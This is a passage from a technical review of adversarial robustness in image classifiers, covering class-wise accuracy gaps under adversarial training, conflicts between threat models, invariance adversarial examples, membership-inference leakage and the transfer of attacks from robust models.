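| 0.2 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

At a training budget of 0.1, average error on unaltered examples rises from 2.1% to 2.6%, but error on the spread-out class rises by more than half.

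The compact class gains accuracy here, whereas every class in the CIFAR-10 experiment lost some. Xu and colleagues therefore added many features that are too weak to survive the attack, like those in the data set of Tsipras and colleagues. Robust training discards them, so both classes lose accuracy, and the spread-out class loses more. This proves that unequal losses can arise even between equally common classes, but not that cats lose accuracy because they are more spread out than cars. Their resemblance to dogs could be the main reason.

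### Larger training budgets

In 2022, Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, tested how the inequality changes with the training budget. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ changes of 16/255, twice the usual limit. These are robust accuracies for a ResNet-50 under a single-step attack. The last column follows from the variances they report:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average, all classes | Relative standard deviation |
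|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 0.39 |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 0.41 |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 0.45 |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 0.48 |

Stronger training made the network more robust on average but less robust on its weakest classes. Accuracy on attacked images of ships nearly doubled, while accuracy on attacked images of cats fell by a third.

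Ma and colleagues measured inequality by the variance of the class accuracies (the square of their standard deviation). The variance rose with the training budget for all their networks and attacks, so they concluded that average robustness and fairness conflict. But variance is misleading when accuracy is very low. Under a stronger, 20-step attack, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 classified only 3.3% of pictures correctly, so its class accuracies could hardly differ much. Training at 16/255 raised the average to 23.9% and the standard deviation from 2.6 to 12.4 points, but inequality fell when measured by the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which dropped from 0.79 to 0.52.

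They also give a proof that, for data like the two-class example, the variance always rises with the training budget. The proof has a gap. It shows that a larger budget lowers one class's error and raises the other's, but this increases the variance only if the class whose error rises already has the higher error. In the two-class example, the compact class starts with the higher error under an attack of 0.2. The difference between the classes therefore shrinks from 22 points to almost nothing at a budget of 0.1, then grows to 24 points with the other class worse.

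### Comparing robust models with one another

Croce and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Among the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models in their collection, the relative standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes fell almost linearly as average robust accuracy rose. Some training methods did not fit this trend. MART, which treats misclassified training pictures differently from the rest, produced a model whose robust accuracy varied more between classes than that of other models with a similar average of about 57%. Robust accuracy on deer was also much lower than standard accuracy would suggest under ℓ∞ attacks, but not under ℓ2 attacks.

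This finding is compatible with those of Xu and Benz and their colleagues, who compared robust models with standard ones and found larger differences between classes in standard accuracy. Croce and colleagues instead compared robust models with one another and found smaller relative differences in robust accuracy. Replacing a standard model with a robust one can make accuracy less even across classes, and then switching to a better robust model can partly reverse this.

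Ma and colleagues also compared robust models, but they changed only the training budget. The models in the RobustBench collection differ in many other ways, and a better architecture or more data can help all classes at once. Part of the trend also arises because the ratio divides the standard deviation by average accuracy. If average robust accuracy rises from 45% to 60% and the standard deviation stays at 15 points, the ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.25, although the classes are as far apart as before.

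An absolute measure can give a different result for similar models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 ℓ2-robust CIFAR-10 models and five ℓ∞-robust ImageNet models from RobustBench. It gave each image a score intended as a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to flip the model's answer, then averaged the scores by class. Models with higher average scores tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. Cats had the lowest score in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models. The score depends on how far the probability of the correct class exceeds that of the runner-up, so higher confidence, which stretches all the scores, may explain some of the larger gaps.

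### Making robust models more even

One remedy is to give weak classes more weight in training. Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight after every epoch in which its accuracy was below average and lowered it otherwise. In an adversarially trained ResNet-56, this reduced the worst class's shortfall in standard accuracy from about 30 points to about 10. But average standard accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%, and average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, while robust accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points.

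Xu and colleagues found that extra weight alone does not make a weak class robust. When they put more weight on keeping the network's answers for deer stable under attack, the answers became more stable but less accurate on unaltered pictures. Training the weak class against larger attacks worked better. By adjusting the weights and attack sizes for individual classes, they raised worst-class robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5% under PGD. Average robust accuracy also rose, from 43.6% to 47.3%, but average standard accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

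A more recent method changes the labels. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, start from *distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each class. Their teacher is already robust. After each epoch, they adjust the teacher's temperature separately for each class:

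1. Measure the student's average loss on attacked training pictures of each class.
2. If a class has an above-average loss, lower its temperature. The teacher's probabilities for that class become more decisive, which gives the student a stronger training signal.
3. If a class has a below-average loss, raise its temperature, which weakens the signal.

A second set of temperatures does the same for unaltered pictures. These are results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

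| Training | Standard accuracy, average / worst class | Robust accuracy, average / worst class | Relative standard deviation of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.57% / 86.30% | 0% / 0% | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.03% / 63.90% | 46.44% / 16.80% | 0.385 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 82.29% / 64.60% | 46.54% / 28.10% | 0.280 |
| Distillation, ordinary temperatures | 82.94% / 66.30% | 51.25% / 25.50% | 0.304 |
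| Distillation, adjusted temperatures | 83.04% / 68.10% | 50.25% / 31.00% | 0.256 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both methods use a teacher. Adjusting the temperatures raised worst-class robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered the average by one point. Adding class weights and larger budgets for weak classes raised worst-class accuracy further, to 35.0%, and lowered the average to 49.17%. The method also requires first training a larger robust network as the teacher. A version without a teacher, which only softens the ordinary labels by different amounts, raised worst-class accuracy from 18.0% to 25.7% and lowered average robust accuracy by about one point.

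On CIFAR-100, the same adjustment raised average robust accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes only from 3.7% to 5.6%, and again lowered the overall average by about one point. None of these methods brings a robust model's accuracy on unaltered pictures close to a standard model's. With adjusted temperatures, the robust model's accuracy on its worst CIFAR-10 class is still 18 points below the standard model's on its own worst class.

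### Groups of people

Xu and colleagues worry that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but they did not test this. Results for object classes don't show whether this happens, because a classifier can be equally accurate on every class and still be less accurate for one group of people within each class. Relying on misleading cues, such as backgrounds, can similarly reduce accuracy for subgroups.

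Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested groups of people directly, using census records in place of images. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year without seeing the person's sex. An adversary could change six numerical features, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. *Balanced accuracy* in this table is the average of the accuracies on high earners and on everyone else. The *parity gap* is the share of men the model labels as high earners minus the share of women:

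| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Parity gap, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard | 76.5% | 19.0 points | 64.1% | 23.9 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 18.5 points | 71.9% | 19.2 points |
| Small network, standard | 78.3% | 18.6 points | 62.8% | 24.2 points |
| Small network, adversarial | 77.5% | 18.3 points | 74.2% | 18.9 points |

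Adversarial training hardly changed the parity gap on unaltered records, but it prevented most of the increase under attack. However, the parity gap does not measure unequal accuracy, since even a perfect classifier would have one if more men than women earned over $50,000. How often the model recognises actual high earners is closer to the comparison between classes. On unaltered records, standard logistic regression recognised high-earning men 12 points more often than high-earning women, and adversarial training widened this difference to 17 points. In the small network, the difference barely changed, from 8.0 to 8.7 points. These are averages of only three runs, which varied by four or five points. Rivas and Frank also cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and colleagues, in which adversarial training worsened a related measure of unfairness on the same data.

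Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the parity gap to adversarial training. At a middle setting, the limit halved the gap under attack but lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for logistic regression and 3.1 points for the small network. With the limit, the small network under attack also went from recognising high-earning men 10 points more often than high-earning women to recognising the women 10 points more often.

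## Other attacks, privacy and effects on other models

A robust model resists the changes in its threat model, but an attacker can make other changes. Some attackers also want information about the training images, or a model they can use to prepare an attack on another model.

### Conflicts between threat models

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model can resist several kinds of change to its inputs. They call two kinds *mutually exclusive* if no classifier can beat guessing when its error is averaged over both. They found such a pair in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data set, where one strong feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, and many other features are each slightly correlated with the label.

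The first kind is an ℓ∞ change of up to 2η, which makes all the weak features follow the wrong class but cannot flip x₁. The second is an ℓ1 change of size 2, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. That is enough to flip x₁, but spread over 10,000 weak features, it moves each by only 0.0002. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%:

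1. Take an example of class +1 and apply the ℓ∞ attack. The weak features now follow class −1, while x₁ still has its usual distribution for class +1.
2. Take an example of class −1 and use the ℓ1 attack to flip x₁. Now x₁ has the distribution for class +1, and the weak features follow class −1.
3. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so a classifier has to treat them alike. However often it is right about one, it is wrong about the other.
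4. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the two accuracies add up to exactly 100%. Better attacks could only lower the sum.

With the numbers used earlier (η = 0.03, and x₁ right 95% of the time), a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack and always wrong under the ℓ1 attack. One that averages the weak features is 0.1% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack and 99.9% accurate under the ℓ1 attack. Standard training produces something close to the averaging classifier, so in this data set, training for ℓ∞ robustness removes the ℓ1 robustness that the standard model had.

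A second theorem gives almost the same result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions among the weak ones. A classifier can withstand such shifts by ignoring those positions, but it then depends on weak features, which the ℓ∞ attack reverses. As N grows, the lowest possible average error approaches 50%. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

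Real networks conflict less sharply. These are results for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 7.84. The last column counts a picture as correct only if the network withstands both attacks:

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
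| Whichever attack is worse for each picture | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

ℓ∞ training gives little protection against ℓ1 changes, but the standard network had none to lose. The conflict here is between different robust networks. Without it, the network trained on both attacks could have reached 66.2% in the last column, the lower of the two specialists' scores, and it fell five points short. It classified all of its training pictures correctly, so some of the loss comes from poor generalisation.

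When an adversary could rotate pictures by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels, the ℓ∞-trained network classified about 9% correctly, little better than the standard network's 5.9%. Training on both pixel changes and rotations raised accuracy under the worse of the two attacks to 65.7%. But an attack that combined a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change reduced it to 56.0%, and on MNIST the same kind of combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

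Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the adversary much less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. The difference can be explained with a linear classifier, where mixing two pixel changes lowers the score by a weighted average of the drops from the two full attacks. That average is never more than the larger drop. This reasoning does not apply to a rotation, because it moves the picture to different weights.

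On MNIST, a network can also look robust to changes it never trained on when it isn't. An ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack that follows the gradient, but only 14.0% under one that uses no gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most of a digit's picture is black, and brightening a black pixel has no effect until its value passes 0.3, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together also learned to ignore low pixel values, and the best of them withstood all three attacks on only 52.4% of pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes another way to train against several norms, warns that attacks with more random starting points might lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures further, though they describe using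 20 to 40 starting points for their gradient attacks.

### Changes that alter the true class

The argument that adversarial training is the ideal data augmentation holds only if the allowed changes never alter the true class. If a change does alter it, a model that ignores the change is wrong.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing a network's hidden activity. This tendency to ignore many changes that matter was not specific to robust training, but Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than standard ones to *small* changes of this type. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs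 between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied in detail *invariance adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered within the budget ε so that their true class changes but the model's answer does not.

A simplified version of their theoretical example has two features. The first, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class by definition. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 95% of the data set, because whoever collected the data left out unusual cases. In the wider world it would match only about half the time. Suppose the adversary can change each feature by up to 0.9, which is enough to flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂:

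| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, by the original labels | Accuracy after x₁ flips, by the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses x₂ | 95% | 95% | 5% |

A benchmark that keeps the original labels ranks the second classifier higher, and adversarial training at this budget also favors it. But the first classifier makes no mistakes. Its robust accuracy is zero only because the benchmark marks its prediction wrong when it correctly changes with the true class. With a budget of 0.4, no allowed change could flip x₁, and the benchmark would rank the two correctly.

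Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a feature like x₂. It helps to identify an 8, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but a digit with many bright pixels may not be an 8.

A smaller budget avoids the problem but can leave the model sensitive to harmless noise, because the norms do not match human perception. On one ImageNet photograph, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was barely visible. Any budget large enough to include that noise also includes the pineapple. A better measure of distance is hard to find. If a measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, giving each new picture the class of its nearest labelled neighbour would classify every picture correctly.

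To test real models, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits and asked 40 people to label them. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the changes succeeded 37% of the time when made by computer and 88% when made by hand. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

On digits altered enough to change their label, within a budget of 0.3, a standard network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The number of such digits was small, but every robust model tested agreed with people less often than the standard network, for each type of change. Adversarially trained networks did worse as their training budget increased, and even those with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the standard network. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training helped, but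 networks with large budgets still did worse than the standard one.

One certified model has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On 100 computer-made pictures within that budget, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade pictures it was right 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and on many of these pictures the correct answer had changed.

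MNIST budgets are far larger than those for photographs. A budget of 0.3 allows a change of 76 brightness steps, compared with eight for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem on photographs once networks can withstand larger changes to them, and they cite a finding that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' small study suggests that the problem already occurs at the usual 8/255 but is still minor.

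In Engstrom and colleagues' representation inversion test, the robust network was insensitive to fewer meaningful changes than the standard one. Tramèr and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because that test allows changes of any size and measures the network's internal activity, while theirs limits the size of the change and measures only the network's answer.

### What a model gives away about its training data

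*Membership inference* means trying to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, learning that someone's record was used would reveal that they had been a patient there. Researchers usually test membership inference on equal numbers of training and test examples, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. In the simplest method, the attacker classifies an example as a member if the model's confidence in the correct class exceeds a threshold.

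Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six robust training methods, three of them certified. They tried membership inference on unaltered pictures and on attacked ones. These are their CIFAR-10 results for the three uncertified methods at 8/255, with one column added. An attacker who only checks whether the model's answer is correct, and calls the picture a member if it is, will be right 50% of the time plus half the difference between training and test accuracy. The third column applies this rule to attacked pictures:

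| Training | Robust accuracy, training / test | Inference expected from that gap | Inference from attacked pictures | Inference from unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% / 0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 96.1% / 46.6% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| TRADES | 76.1% / 46.5% | 64.8% | 67.1% | 61.2% |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on large changes in place of a fixed limit | 40.6% / 25.9% | 57.3% | 64.2% | 67.2% |

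All three robust networks leaked more about which pictures they were trained on than the standard one did. For the PGD-trained network, the robust generalisation gap accounts for almost all the leakage from attacked pictures. On unaltered pictures, its training and test accuracy differ by only 12.7 points, which alone would give an inference accuracy of about 56%. The measured figure was 74.9% because the network was also more confident on the training pictures it classified correctly than on the test pictures it classified correctly.

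Robust training pushes a network to keep its answer steady when a training picture is changed slightly, and a large network can learn to do this for the training pictures without learning to do it for new ones. A steady answer under attack is therefore a sign that the picture was in the training set. Each training picture also has more influence on a robust network than on a standard one. When Song and colleagues left out a few pictures and retrained, the robust network's confidence on those pictures changed more than the standard network's did.

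Larger training budgets made the leak worse. Inference from attacked pictures was right 66.5% of the time at 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. The results also varied widely between classes. For the PGD-trained network, inference from unaltered pictures was right for 90% of cats but only 64% of cars. This is probably because cats have a larger gap in performance between training and test pictures, as robust networks tend to do worst on new pictures of cats.

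Song and colleagues' summary that all six methods increase the risk holds on Yale Face, a set of photographs of 38 people, but not on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. On Yale Face, inference accuracy rose from 55.9% for the standard network to as much as 76.1% for a certified one. On Fashion-MNIST, the certified networks leaked less than the standard one, with inference accuracies of at most 52.7%, compared with 57.1%. These networks had classified only 75% to 90% of their unaltered training pictures correctly, and a model that fits its training set poorly reveals little about it.

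Croce and colleagues later measured the leak across the RobustBench collection and found that it varied widely, with some robust models leaking less than a standard model. The generalisation gap predicted the leak well, but robust accuracy did not. On attacked pictures, guessing whether a picture was in the training set from the model's confidence worked hardly better than guessing from whether its answer was right. The PGD row of the table shows the same pattern.

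The two sets of results are compatible. Song and colleagues' PGD-trained network was severely overfitted, while many models in the collection came from researchers who had tried to avoid overfitting, for instance by stopping training early. Robust training creates a large gap between training and test accuracy unless researchers take steps to prevent it, and the privacy leak comes from that gap.

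Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, argued that adversarial training can raise or lower the leak, depending on the budget and the size of the training set. The proof uses normally distributed features and measures the leak by the difference between test and training loss. It relies on the same mistaken formula as Chen and colleagues' proof, but its conclusion still holds once the formula is corrected. In the one-feature example used earlier to explain Chen and colleagues' proof, now with Hayes's loss and ε = 0.5, the difference averages 1.41 for standard training and 1.38 for robust training with one training example. With 16 examples, it is 0.05 for standard training and 0.12 for robust training. At ε = 3, robust training leaks less for any number of examples, but only because the classifier usually ignores the feature and learns almost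 nothing, much like the certified networks on Fashion-MNIST.

### Adversarial examples that work on other models

An attacker often cannot inspect the model they want to fool, but they can prepare adversarial examples on a *source* model they have and try them on the *target*. *Attack transferability* is how often these examples fool the target. A publicly available robust model may therefore affect the security of other people's models, by being a better or worse source than a standard one.

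Croce and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one model also fool others, using their CIFAR-10 models, some additional standard ones, and the benchmark's usual limits on perturbation size. The examples transferred well between standard models and between robust ones. They transferred worst from robust models to standard ones, for every robust source and both norms. This suggests that publishing a robust model gives attackers little help against standard models.

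Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion on ImageNet. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then made adversarial examples on standard and robust versions of four small ones and tried them on both versions of eight larger ones. These are the average accuracies of the targets, where lower figures mean better transfer:

| Source of the attack | Standard targets | Robust targets |
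|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust sources were more effective than standard ones in all 32 combinations of architectures when the target was robust, and in 27 of 32 when it was standard. The five exceptions were mostly pairs of related architectures, such as a small and a large EfficientNet. A robust source has no advantage when the attacker has a standard model very similar to the target.

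The robust targets did much better than the standard targets against attacks from standard models, but much worse against attacks from robust models. Their lower accuracy without an attack explains only part of the worse result, since they kept about a fifth of that accuracy under attack from robust models, while the standard targets kept about a third of theirs. Someone who tests a robust model only with adversarial examples from standard models will overestimate its security. However, the attack used here was far outside the targets' threat model.

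Different attack sizes probably explain much of the disagreement with Croce and colleagues. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255, eight times as much. These models classified no more than 13% of pictures correctly under PGD at only 5/255, so at 16/255 nearly every attack on the source model should succeed. Croce and colleagues attacked their models at the budget that the benchmark uses to test robustness. Many of these attacks fail even on the robust source model, and the resulting pictures are less likely to fool other models.

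The strength of the source's own training matters too. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied it directly, using ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets. Their attacks were *targeted*, which means that each had to make the target give one particular wrong answer. Such attacks normally transfer poorly. These are success rates at an attack budget of 16/255:

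| Target | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (convolutional) | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For convolutional targets, attack success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1, which allows an average change of about a fifteenth of a brightness step per pixel value. It fell at larger budgets and kept falling above 1. Against robust targets, success rose substantially with the robustness of the source. Awad and colleagues also found that robust sources work best against robust targets.

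Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features each model uses. A strongly robust source doesn't use non-robust features, so an attack designed on it leaves them unchanged, and a standard target can still rely on them. A slightly robust source still uses many of them, but apparently fewer that are peculiar to one network. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers a second explanation, compatible with the first, in which transferability depends on how smoothly the source's loss changes and how closely its gradients resemble the target's. If increasing robustness makes the loss smoother but the gradients less like a standard model's, transferability would first rise and then fall.

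The same pattern may account for Croce and colleagues' result. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), an earlier CIFAR-10 study by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, found that attacks aimed at any wrong answer transferred slightly better from robust sources only if the training budget was at most about ⅛ in the ℓ2 norm. Transfer peaked near 1/16. The benchmark's ℓ2 budget is 0.5, four times the upper limit, and most of the ℓ∞ models in the collection were trained to withstand changes that can be larger still in the ℓ2 norm.

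It is less clear that Awad and colleagues' models count as slightly robust. Their budget of 2/255 is half the benchmark's for ImageNet. But changing every pixel value by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 3, thirty times the budget at which Springer and colleagues saw the peak. The two budgets use different norms, so they are only roughly comparable. The peak is also broad, since even at a budget of 1 the robust source beat the standard one on eight of the ten targets Springer and colleagues list.

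Awad and colleagues attribute their result to robust models relying on parts of objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs, that matter to many other models as well. Their evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influence a few models' answers, which is weak support for a general mechanism. Their attack method may also have contributed, since they chose one that transfers between architectures much better than PGD does, while Croce and colleagues used PGD and a simpler one-step attack. None of these studies varied the source's training budget, the size of the attack and the attack method together on one data set, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the disagreement.
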